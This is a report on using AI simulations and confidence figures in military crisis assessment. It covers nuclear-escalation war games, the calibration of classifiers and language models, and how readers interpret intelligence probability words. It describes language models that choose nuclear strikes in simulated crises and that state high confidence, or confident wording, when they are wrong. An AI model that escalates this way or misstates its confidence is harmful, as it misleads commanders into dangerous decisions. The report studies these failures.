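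Payne can't be sure that the deadline caused the change, because the deadline games also used different scenarios. Players in one scenario were told that success "requires decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges the problem but thinks the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios to suggest that the time limit was the cause. Settling the question would require running the same scenario with and without a deadline.

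### How much 21 games can show

The 95% figure must mean 20 of 21 games, because no other count out of 21 rounds to 95%. Its 95% Wilson interval, the method used earlier for small sets of past crises, runs from about 77% to 99%. For GPT-5.2, Payne reports strategic nuclear war in 14% of plays, which is 2 of 14, with an interval from about 4% to 40%. Both cases were accidents, so GPT-5.2 deliberately chose strategic war in 0 of 14 plays, with an interval from 0% to 22%. The 14% therefore partly reflects the accident rate that Payne wrote into the rules.

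Small samples can still reveal large effects. The interval for GPT-5.2's rate of tactical use is about 68% to 100% with deadlines and 3% to 56% without them. These intervals don't overlap, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

All these intervals assume that the plays were independent, but Payne's were not. The same three models met repeatedly across seven scenarios, and two of each model's 14 plays come from the single game it played against itself, so the true uncertainty is probably greater than these intervals show.

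More runs would narrow the interval, but only for the scenarios in the test. Suppose the 734 attacks in 1,000 runs came from ten scenarios with 100 runs each. Runs of the same scenario tend to end alike. A standard formula converts them into an equivalent number of independent runs:

effective runs = N ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here N is the total number of runs, m is the number per scenario, and r is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If r is 0.6, the 1,000 runs give about as much information as 17 independent ones. The range is then about 49% to 89%, compared with about 71% to 76% if all 1,000 runs are treated as independent.

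Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording, and asked every version five times. That produced about 380,000 responses, but they treated the scenario as the unit of analysis because answers within a scenario are related.

All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. A staff officer who asked only once would have no sign that a second answer might differ.

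Repeating a simulation can't remove a bias that every run shares. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) compares this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise but wrong weight. To detect the bias, an analyst needs to compare the model's results with something outside the model.

### How the setup changes the answer

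Elbaum and Panter tested how easily a user could reduce escalation. They reran the neutral version of Rivera's game with one small model, Mistral-7B, ten times per setting. They varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and separately added short instructions to a prompt of about 1,800 words. In one instruction they asked the model to write down how it would balance its goals against the risk of an unwanted reaction, and in another they asked for strategies for de-escalation.

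| Setting | Average escalation score per country |
|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0, original prompt | 6.37 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 |
| Added instruction to balance goals and risks | 4.61 |
| Added instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 |

A few dozen words cut the average score by 57%. Nuclear actions fell from about six across the ten original runs to none in another ten, though ten runs are too few to rule out a nuclear action in future runs. A 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8%.

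Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature, since users can easily control escalation. This is reasonable for a model that gives advice, although they tested only one model. Their conclusion doesn't help someone who wants a forecast, because instructions that calm a simulated adversary don't affect the real one, and the experiment doesn't show which of the five scores is closest to how a real government would act.

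Temperature can change a percentage even more directly. Suppose a model at temperature 1 picks "attack" 60% of the time and "wait" 40% of the time, and the choice comes down to a single word. At temperature T, the share of attacks becomes:

0.6^(1/T) ÷ (0.6^(1/T) + 0.4^(1/T))

At a temperature of 0.5 the share rises to 69%, and at 0.01 it is practically 100%. The model and the scenario are the same in all three cases. The effect is harder to calculate when a model reasons at length before choosing. But a developer still has to pick a temperature, and no setting is correct for forecasting a war.

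Other details of the prompt also affect the percentage. In Jensen and colleagues' scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, but the study can't separate knowledge from bias. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike changed the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Average rates also varied by model, from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM.

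*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) varies only the language of the prompt. Each model was given the same nine rounds of rising tension between two fictional countries, only one of which has nuclear weapons, and asked to decide the tenth. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) simulated the Greenland dispute with eight models and found that the framing of the dispute affected all of them similarly. The models became more escalatory when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. In English, prompts stressing international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back near its original level.

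League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that the rules might matter most. In their first game, two nuclear powers with a border dispute staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They avoided war again after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use began only when the researchers gave that side the explicit goal of resolving the dispute on its own terms. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's picked from a list, so League and Dawson don't know which difference explains why their early games stayed calmer than his. They ran each version only a few times.

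League and Dawson contrast their explanation with the one in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), which points to the training data. Published writing on nuclear strategy is full of threats and resolve and has much less about accepting a limited defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while private doubts rarely reach the training data. League and Dawson propose testing their own explanation with a few hundred runs of one model and one scenario, changing the goals and the list of moves separately. Until someone runs that test, a high percentage could reflect the model, the rules or both.

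### When a frequency becomes a forecast

To turn a simulated frequency into a forecast, a staff would have to keep the model, prompt, temperature and rules fixed, run the simulation on many live disputes before their outcomes were known, and compare the results with what happened. Suppose it did this for 200 disputes. In 40 of them, more than 90% of the runs ended in an attack, but only six of those 40 disputes led to a real one. The next time more than 90% of runs ended in an attack, the staff should report a probability of about 15%, with a range of roughly 7% to 29%. The simulation would still be useful if attacks were rarer in the other 160 disputes.

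Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues provide such a record. Payne writes that simulation is a powerful tool only if researchers calibrate it against known patterns of human reasoning. Jensen and colleagues had neither correct answers nor human answers to compare with the models' choices. Comparing those choices with records of real crises could show whether models choose threats or force about as often as governments have. It couldn't show whether a dispute has a 60% chance of escalating when a model escalates it in 60% of runs.

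The historical record is a rough check on Payne's 95%. Nuclear-armed states have confronted each other several times since 1945 without using a nuclear weapon. In 1962 the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, a kind of move that no model made in any of the 21 games. Payne suggests that survivorship bias may partly explain the peaceful record, since people can study only the crises that ended without nuclear use. But a limited nuclear strike would have left many people alive to record it. A better defence of the simulation is that its scenarios were more extreme than most real crises, though this also means that the 95% can't be applied to nuclear crises in general.

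Past crises are a poor test here too, since their outcomes may be in the models' training data. League and Dawson saw an example in a set of Napoleonic war games, where France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of earlier events in the game. They suggest also comparing models with human players and mathematically optimal play, but accept that none of these comparisons fully solves the problem.

Payne did score one kind of forecast, the models' predictions of each other's next move. Claude's predictions came within 50 points of the actual move 66% of the time, on a scale that runs up to 1,000, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2 and 51% for Gemini. But the models missed some moves that decided games. In one game, Claude was well ahead one turn before the deadline and expected GPT-5.2 to stage a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities instead and won. Forecasts based on an opponent's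 past restraint can fail even in a game with fixed rules, so they can also fail against a government whose rules are unwritten.

### Uses that need no probability

In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary first published by RealClearDefense, Peters (2026) argues that the Pentagon should use AI to understand escalation pathways and how adversaries may react to American plans. He imagines a model estimating China's response to a conventional strike on a naval base on Hainan: a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, 20% of no response, 10% of a nuclear strike on Guam and 2% of a nuclear strike on Hawaii. In his proposal, commanders would treat these estimates as one input among several, and humans would still make the decision.

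Peters is right that planners have to think about these reactions whether or not they use AI, but his percentages are the weakest part of the proposal. They add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a blockade, a cyberattack or a strike on satellites. When Jensen and colleagues reran some of their escalation questions with a "none of the above" option, models chose it in 19% of their answers, though reviewers could match many of those answers to a listed option. Peters also says it would be irresponsible not to use AI models if they can predict an adversary's response better than humans can. Nobody has yet shown that they can do this for nuclear crises, and a commander would need such evidence before relying on the difference between 10% and 2% in Peters's example.

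Simulations are easier to justify as a way to find escalation paths that planners have overlooked. A path found in one run can be worth studying, because the staff only has to judge whether each step is plausible and doesn't need a percentage to do that. For example, accidents occurred in 18 of Payne's 21 games, but no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, and opponents treated accidents as deliberate. A staff reading those transcripts might ask how an adversary would learn that a stray missile was an accident, and why it would believe the explanation. It might also check whether its own ultimatum gives the other side a last moment to strike, as the deadlines did in Payne's games.

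More runs still make it easier to find rare paths. A path that appears in 2% of runs has a 95% chance of turning up at least once in 149 runs. But failing to find a path doesn't show that the real danger is small, because some models may never produce it. No adversary made a concession in Payne's runs, so a staff that relied on them might not prepare a way for a real adversary to back down.

Panda and Reddie see language models as most useful for helping people run war games. The models can write scenarios and updates, look for inconsistencies before play begins, suggest adversary moves a human team hasn't considered, and sort through hundreds of pages of notes afterwards. People still make the decisions the game is meant to study. The models can make errors, but experienced players and analysts can catch many of them by reading the material.

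If plan A leads to an attack in 30% of simulated runs and plan B in 50%, a staff might rank A above B without believing either figure. The ranking still assumes that the model responds to the difference between the plans as the adversary would. That assumption is weaker than saying the 30% is correct, but it needs testing. At the least, the staff should vary the model, the wording and the adversary's goals and check whether A stays ahead.

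When a simulation turns up a plausible path, the staff can describe it to the commander without saying how many runs produced it. The Irregular Warfare Center warns that planners who see a pre-emptive strike ranked as the best option in six of ten simulations will carry that number into their assessment of the real threat. The Center's warning is not based on a measurement of this effect, but the staff lose little by leaving the number out, because it is not the probability of an attack.

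## Can an AI model's stated confidence be trusted?

An AI model's stated confidence can be trusted only for the kinds of cases where someone has checked it against outcomes. Developers can often correct an overconfident model if they have thousands of cases with known answers. Far fewer such cases exist for escalation, and an adversary may be trying to make them misleading.

The meaning of a confidence figure depends on the type of software. A classifier, which sorts inputs such as satellite images into fixed categories, gives each category a score. A language model writes text, and a developer can get a confidence figure from it in several ways, which may produce different figures.

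### How a classifier's scores become percentages

Suppose a classifier has to decide whether an image shows a missile launcher, a truck or a decoy. It first calculates a raw score for each category, say 4 for launcher, 2 for truck and 1 for decoy. A formula called softmax turns the raw scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of category k = e^(z_k) ÷ (sum of e^z over all categories)

Here z is a raw score and e is about 2.718. In this example the launcher gets about 84%, the truck 11% and the decoy 4%.

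The classifier's percentages add up to 100% whatever the image shows. A picture of a school bus would still get a percentage for each of the three categories, because "none of these" isn't an option. The formula doesn't ensure that the classifier is right 84% of the time when its top score is 84%.

Training tends to push a classifier's top score too high. Developers usually train a classifier with a penalty of −ln(share), where the share is the probability it gave the correct category. Raising that share from 90% to 99% cuts the penalty from 0.105 to 0.010, so training keeps rewarding higher confidence even after the classifier gets almost every training image right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, observed this in an image classifier whose error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% late in training while its probabilities got worse.

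Expected calibration error measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its accuracy. It groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If a classifier gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 48 right (80%), the gap for that group is 10 points. If it gives another 40 answers at 60% confidence and gets 24 right (60%), that gap is zero, and the overall calibration error is 6 points. On a standard set of images in 100 categories, a small network of an older design had a calibration error of about 5 points, while a more accurate network with 110 layers had a calibration error of 16.5 points.

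### Recalibration on held-out data

The simplest correction that Guo and colleagues tested, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by the same number T before applying softmax:

share of category k = e^(z_k/T) ÷ (sum of e^(z/T) over all categories)

With T = 2, the launcher's share falls from 84% to 63%, the truck's rises to 23% and the decoy's to 14%. The launcher still comes first, so the classifier's answer doesn't change. Changing the temperature in a simulated crisis works the same way, but no setting was correct in that case. For the classifier, the developer can check answers against held-out data, meaning labelled images that it didn't train on, and pick the T that gives the lowest average penalty.

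Guo and colleagues fitted T, a single number, for the 110-layer network on 5,000 held-out images and tested it on 10,000 others. The calibration error fell from 16.5 percentage points to 1.3.

A model with a low average error can still make confident mistakes. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) describes a search for such mistakes in classifiers. The researchers first recalibrated the classifiers with temperature scaling so that any overconfident errors they found would be systematic.

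Guo and colleagues also assume that the held-out data and the later test data come from the same distribution. A change in the base rate alone can break that assumption. Suppose half the held-out images show launchers, and a launcher score of 90% is right 90% of the time. Suppose also that only one object in 20 is a launcher in the field. Even if every type of object looks the same as before, a 90% score will be right only about 32% of the time, by Bayes' rule.

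An adversary can make a model's confidence scores unreliable by changing what it has to classify. Suppose a model gives each of 100 objects in the field a 90% chance of being a launcher, and 90 of them are real launchers. The adversary then sets out 100 inflatable launchers of a new type, and the model gives them the same score. Only 90 of the 200 objects, or 45%, are now real launchers. Testing on the developer's held-out images would not reveal this problem, because none of them shows the new decoy.

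### The Air Force test disclosed in 2021

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test in which a target-recognition program failed when the viewpoint changed. Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding* credits the original report, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, to the military news site Defense One. The experimental program first searched for a single surface-to-surface missile using a sensor that viewed the ground at an angle. It then had to search for several missiles using data from a second sensor almost directly overhead.

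Both well-known figures refer to the program after the change. The 25% is Simpson's spoken estimate of its accuracy, "maybe about 25 percent of the time", and the 90% is his account of its confidence. Some retellings changed what the figures mean. *Problemas en reconocimiento de blancos por parte de la inteligencia artificial*, a summary from the Argentine defence university UNDEF, presents the 90% as the program's performance in good conditions. This version shows that accuracy fell but omits the more dangerous fact that confidence stayed high.

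Simpson's wording, "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time", is ambiguous. If the average confidence score was 90%, confidence exceeded accuracy by 65 points, about four times the worst calibration error that Guo and colleagues found in any network before recalibration. If the program gave a high score to 90% of the images, at least 65 of every 100 images had a high score and a wrong answer. Either would be a severe failure, but the figures are rough because the report doesn't give the number of images, the accuracy before the change or the definition of a correct answer.

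Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. Recalibrating the program on more images from the first sensor probably wouldn't have helped, because the problem appeared only with the second. Recalibrating on images from the second sensor could have lowered the scores, but it might not have lowered them enough, and it would not have made the answers right. Raising T moves the shares toward equal, so a classifier with three categories can't give its top answer less than 33%.

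More varied data would be a better remedy, but militaries often can't get it. They may have many overhead images of a target and almost none from other angles, and photographs of Chinese and Russian missiles are harder to get than photographs of pedestrians. Developers increasingly add artificial images to the data. If they also use artificial images for recalibration, the model's stated confidence may match its accuracy on those images better than its accuracy on the battlefield.

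A classifier that sorts crises into "will escalate" and "won't escalate" would have less data than Guo and colleagues, who had 5,000 held-out images for a single network. That is more than ten times the number of international crises in a century of records.

### Four confidence figures from one language model

Suppose a developer asks a language model how likely the adversary is to attack within 72 hours. In this invented example, the model could give four different figures from the same evidence.

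| How the developer gets the figure | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word | 73.4% | How strongly the model favours one word over the other |
| Ask for a percentage | 85% | Which number the model writes |
| Ask ten times and count the answers | "Yes" 9 times | How stable the answer is |
| Ask for a written assessment | "An attack is likely" | Which hedging word the model chooses |

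The 73.4% comes from token probabilities. A token is a word or part of a word, and a language model uses softmax to give every possible next token a probability. If "yes" gets 58% and "no" gets 21%, dividing 58 by their total of 79 gives 73.4%. As with a share of simulated runs, the decimal place describes the model's output, not the danger.

Token probabilities are most useful when the answer is a single word or letter. In a longer answer, "the adversary will attack" and "an attack will follow" mean the same thing but split the probability between them. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, note that simple methods can count these differences in wording as real uncertainty. The developer also needs access to the probabilities, which a chat window doesn't show.

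Users can ask a model for a percentage without special access to it, but the model generates that number as text, like the rest of its answer. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) summarizes earlier research which found that stated confidence is less reliable than token probabilities and more prone to overconfidence. In one experiment it cites, models stated almost the maximum confidence whether their answers were right or wrong. However, careful prompting has produced well-calibrated percentages for short factual questions. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) notes that people take multiples of five as approximate and other numbers as precise. A model can write "73.4%" as easily as "75%", but a reader may assume there was a reason for the extra precision.

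Asking a model the same question several times shows how much its answers vary. Researchers often group the answers by meaning before measuring agreement, so that differences in wording don't count as disagreement. But the extra runs take time, and with ten runs, the share giving a particular answer can only be a multiple of 10%. As with repeated simulations, the runs can also agree and still share the same error.

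Hedging words are the easiest of the four to read, but models may not use them when they should. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from short extracts. It answered incorrectly 67% of the time but hedged in only 7.5% of its responses. Ulmer and colleagues' own analysis of five commercial models found calibration errors as high as 44%. Some models used confident and doubtful wording exactly where it was warranted, while others tended to sound surer when they were wrong.

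A label such as "confidence: 90%" can be as ambiguous as Rhombus Power's "80% certainty" about the invasion of Ukraine. Even if the model writes "there is a 30% chance of attack" above the label, a hurried reader may take the 90% as the chance of attack.

### What a model means by "likely"

In August 2026, Petridis and colleagues reported how 19 language models translate 11 probability words and phrases into numbers. They asked each model ten times to give each expression a number from 0 to 100, then repeated the test and also asked for a short explanation. They compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

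The models put the words in the same order as people did, and nearly all agreed on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". Models gave most other words higher numbers than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among models and 37 among people. The upward shift seemed about 2 points larger on average for negative words such as "unlikely", but Petridis and colleagues treat this extra shift as only suggestive.

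If a model uses "unlikely" for a somewhat higher probability than its reader assumes, the reader of "an attack is unlikely" will think an attack is less likely than the model estimates. How military readers interpret such words is a separate problem. The test presented the words without context and used only one wording of the instructions, so the gap could differ in a real assessment.

Petridis and colleagues then tested whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave the model a number and asked for a matching word, then asked in a separate query what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's second number differed from the original by about 4.5 points on average. Always answering 50 would give an average error of about 25 points. Four small models did worse than that, including GPT-5.4 nano, with an average error of nearly 27 points.

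Asking for explanations usually made each model's answers more consistent, but it made different models disagree more. It also caused some strange errors, such as an explanation in which GPT-5.4 nano reversed the scale and gave "impossible" a 90% chance. A staff that tests a large model and then installs a smaller one on a ship therefore can't assume that the same words will mean the same thing to both models.

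Duan and colleagues instead measured how often models are right when they use particular phrases. They first compiled human estimates for 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings each. They then had models answer questions with these phrases, recorded whether each answer was right, and fitted a number to each phrase to best predict correctness. The numbers for GPT-4o on science questions differed greatly from the human estimates.

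| Phrase | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers | Human estimate |
|---|---|---|
| "Absolutely certain" | 100% | 92% |
| "Confident" | 84% | 90% |
| "I think" | 71% | 63% |
| "Almost certain" | 68% | 92% |
| "Very likely" | 36% | 85% |
| "Likely" | 0% | 66% |

The fitting method pulls similarly spelled phrases towards each other, and some phrases appear too rarely to have stable values, so the 0% doesn't mean that every answer containing "likely" will be wrong. The fitted values also don't show how GPT-4o interprets the phrases. The order is still worrying, because "I think" was a more reliable sign of a correct answer than "very likely" was.

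The two studies are compatible. Both included GPT-4o, which did fairly well on the consistency test, with an average error of 7 points. A model can give a sensible number when asked what "likely" means and still write "likely" beside answers that are usually wrong. A developer who checks only the model's definitions would miss that failure.

### Recalibrating a language model

Developers can recalibrate a language model's confidence too. Duan and colleagues tested several measures for GPT-4o on two sets of maths problems and one set of medical questions. They used both temperature scaling and isotonic regression. Isotonic regression replaces each score with the success rate observed at about that score, and never assigns a lower probability to a higher score.

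| Measure | Calibration error before | After temperature scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging words with fitted values | 13.1 points | 3.6 points | 2.8 points |
| Token probabilities of one answer | 12.4 points | 6.1 points | 4.0 points |
| Agreement between answers, grouped by meaning | 67.2 points | 43.4 points | 5.0 points |

The 67.2 points partly reflect how Duan and colleagues converted the agreement scores, which weren't probabilities, to a scale from 0 to 1. Correcting the scores with isotonic regression nearly removed the problem. But every test question came from the same sets as the questions used for the correction, so the results don't show whether the correction would still work if a developer made it using medical questions and then used the model to judge a naval standoff.

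GPT-4o is also an old model by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may be better calibrated. AI systems have recently matched or beaten skilled human forecasters in public contests. That is a good sign, but it doesn't prove good calibration, because a forecaster can earn a good Brier score while being overconfident. Suppose a forecaster says 95% for events that happen 80% of the time, and 5% for events that happen 20% of the time. Its Brier score is about 0.18, better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. But a commander who saw "95%" would not know that one in five of its near-certain forecasts is wrong.

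### What readers think a model knows

A model may have useful internal confidence but fail to convey it to readers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured this gap in experiments with 301 people in the United States. *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published the study (UC Irvine, 2025).

Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Steyvers and colleagues knew the models' token probabilities but didn't show them to participants. The researchers also chose questions across a wide range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right.

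Participants generally thought the models were more accurate than they were, and had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. At this task, the models' token probabilities had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Participants who read the models' normal explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. The token probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it.

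In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the models' explanations and the stated confidence ("sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure"). For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for long explanations and 34 for short ones. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Likewise, a page of fluent reasoning beneath the 73.4% could make the estimate more convincing without helping anyone judge it.

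Steyvers and colleagues suggest two causes. Developers train models partly on human ratings, and people tend to prefer detailed answers, so the models may learn to sound convincing. A model also writes its explanation after choosing an answer, and the text that follows most naturally from an answer is usually a defence of it. The experiments didn't test either cause.

Steyvers and colleagues reanalysed answers already collected, keeping only the cases in which the model's wording matched its internal confidence, with "not sure" used when token confidence was low and "sure" when it was high. In these cases, participants' estimates were better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was not a live trial of such a system.

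But better estimates of the model's reliability didn't lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. They could sometimes recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it. Intelligence officers should know more about an adversary than these participants knew about physics, so they might do better. But in the GPT-3.5 experiments, people who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were not clearly better at judging the model, so officers would need to be tested, however expert they believe they are.

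### What a developer would have to test

Before showing a confidence figure for an escalation judgement, a developer would have to define the event, the time window and the assumed friendly action. The developer would also have to keep the model, prompt, settings and data sources the same, because a change to any of them, such as a software update, could make earlier test results irrelevant.

The developer would next record forecasts before the outcomes are known and check them for both calibration and discrimination. The shortage of cases matters most at this step. Suppose the system gives each of 30 events a chance of about 70%, and 21 of them happen. The observed rate matches the forecast, but the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate runs from about 52% to 83%, so the system could still be seriously overconfident or underconfident.

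An overall result can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a system gives a 70% chance of escalation to 50 border disputes and 50 naval standoffs. If 45 of the border disputes and 25 of the naval standoffs escalate, the total is 70 out of 100, and the system appears perfectly calibrated. But a commander at sea should have been given an estimate of 50%. The developer should therefore report results by type of crisis. It should also exclude all data on some adversaries, regions and sensors when building the system, then test the system on that data. Randomly held-out cases are too similar to the training data to test distribution shift.

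Testing whether an adversary could deceive the system requires people who try to fool it. They could add decoys to its images, plant false reports of troop movements in its sources, or make an exercise look like preparation for war. The developer would record whether the system's stated confidence falls when the evidence becomes unreliable. If stated confidence rises instead, it could help an adversary mislead the commander.

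For a language model, the developer should also compare the four kinds of confidence. If the model states 85%, gives "yes" a token probability of 55% and changes its answer when someone rewords the question, neither number should be displayed without further work. Agreement among the four would be reassuring, but the developer would still need to check the model's estimates against outcomes.

In the last test, officers would read assessments whose outcomes are known to the developer but not to them. Only some of the assessments would include the confidence figure, and the explanations would vary in length. The figure is worth showing only if it helps officers tell sound assessments from unsound ones.

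Most developers could not complete all these tests for attacks between states, because such attacks are so rare. They could complete the tests for more frequent events, such as missile tests or ships leaving port, and show a confidence figure only for those events.

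## How do planners and commanders read probability words and numbers?

People can interpret the same probability word as very different odds. Numbers remove that ambiguity, and in experiments with national security officials they did not make readers more eager to take risks. But officials who had to give numbers were more overconfident than those who answered in words. The numbers in those experiments were round and came from human analysts, so the results apply only partly to an AI estimate such as 73.4%.

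### Kent's "serious possibility"

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union and its satellites that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the CIA board that oversaw such estimates, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent put the chance of attack at about 65%. The official was taken aback, because he and his staff had assumed a much lower figure.

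Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. None of them had noticed that they disagreed about the danger when they agreed on the wording. *NIE-29/1* (1951), a follow-up estimate, repeated the phrase.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, set out to assign odds to probability words. They first listed 11 phrases and gave each a number, but they decided that intelligence was too inexact to support such fine distinctions and that readers would miss them. Their second attempt had five grades between certainty and impossibility.

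| Phrase | Chance | Margin either way |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points |

Kent wanted analysts to use "possible" only for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and never to modify it with a word like "serious". Under this rule, an analyst could write "a nuclear strike is possible" to tell a staff to make contingency plans without claiming to know the odds.

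Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", objected. One accused him of giving language "a bogus precision". Kent conceded that many readers were poets too and might miss a carefully chosen meaning. He gave up trying to get the agencies to adopt a fixed vocabulary, and the CIA's editors later noted that the efforts at quantification in Kent's essay "did not prevail".

### The American, British and NATO scales

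American agencies eventually adopted a scale much like Kent's. The current one is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, the rule for analysts described earlier. The last column of the table below shows what people, on average, take the first phrase in each row to mean in ordinary use. The averages come from a 1990 review by Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz, as cited in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017).

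| Words in Directive 203 | Official meaning | Ordinary meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | not available |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | 8% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | 16% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | 69% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | 85% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | 86% |

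Two of the ordinary meanings fall outside the official bands. People treat "almost certain" as barely stronger than "very likely", so they may allow for a 14% chance of error when the analyst meant at most 5%. The gap for "unlikely" is more dangerous in a crisis. An analyst who thinks the chance of attack is 40% can correctly write "unlikely", and a commander who doesn't know the scale may read that as 16%. If moving the ships is worthwhile at any chance above 25%, that commander will wrongly leave them in port.

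Allies use different scales. Britain's "probability yardstick" has seven terms: "remote chance" (up to about 5%), "highly unlikely" (10–20%), "unlikely" (25–35%), "realistic possibility" (40–50%), "likely" (55–75%), "highly likely" (80–90%) and "almost certain" (95% or more). The ranges have gaps between them, so there is no term for an estimate of 38%. "Realistic possibility" is also the kind of phrase Kent wanted to ban. NATO uses five terms: "highly unlikely" (below 10%), "unlikely" (10–40%), "even chance" (40–60%), "likely" (60–90%) and "highly likely" (above 90%).

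These differences could matter in a combined headquarters. A 42% chance of attack is "unlikely" on the American scale, a "realistic possibility" on the British one and an "even chance" on NATO's. The invented panel's 73.4% would be "likely" on all three. Replacing the number with that word removes the unjustified decimal, but an American reader would then know only that the chance is between 55% and 80%.

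Directive 203 distinguishes analytic confidence from likelihood and bars analysts from stating both in the same sentence. Analysts usually rate confidence as high, moderate or low. The rule prevents a common misreading. Given the sentence "we have moderate confidence that an attack is very likely", a reader may take "moderate" as lowering the likelihood and infer a chance of about 65%. The analyst may have meant that the chance is about 85%, but that this estimate depends on two sources who could be wrong.

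### Do the scales work?

An official scale helps only if readers know it or look it up. The Defense Intelligence Agency's version has 34 terms for them to learn, as Friedman and colleagues point out. In the 1960s, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement on other expressions. Readers may therefore need a scale less for "probable" than for "possible".

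Agencies could also change the scale to fit its readers. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, derived scales from evidence about how people understand probability words. In two studies, people understood these scales better than the ones then used by the US National Intelligence Council, Britain's Defence Intelligence and the UN's climate panel. The most effective method used how well each word fits different probabilities, rather than a single number for each word. For example, someone might feel that "unlikely" fits 15% perfectly, 30% fairly well and 60% not at all.

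Even a better scale describes a typical reader, and any member of Kent's board could have read the words differently. Putting the range beside the word, as in "likely (55–80%)", would spare readers from remembering the scale and would show an ally which scale the analyst used. This would matter even more in text from a language model, since models use these words differently from people.

### The argument over numbers

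Many analysts have refused to replace probability words with numbers. The Defense Intelligence Agency's 2015 guidance said it did not condone percentages for likelihood in its products. In 2007 the National Intelligence Council explained that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". If this illusion-of-rigour argument is right, leaders who see a number will think the evidence is stronger than it is and act too readily. A second argument is that analysts think about uncertainty in words, so they make mistakes when they have to use numbers, much as people do when speaking a foreign language.

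Defenders of numbers reply that vague words conceal disagreement, as they did on Kent's board, and protect analysts from blame. An analyst who writes "serious possibility" can claim to have been right whether or not the attack comes. Words can also leave out the judgement a decision depends on. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan because this offered "the best prospect for success". Friedman and colleagues object that the best available chance may still be too low to justify the deployment. In *War and Chance*, Friedman (2019) argues more broadly that analysts can form explicit probabilities coherently and defend them politically.

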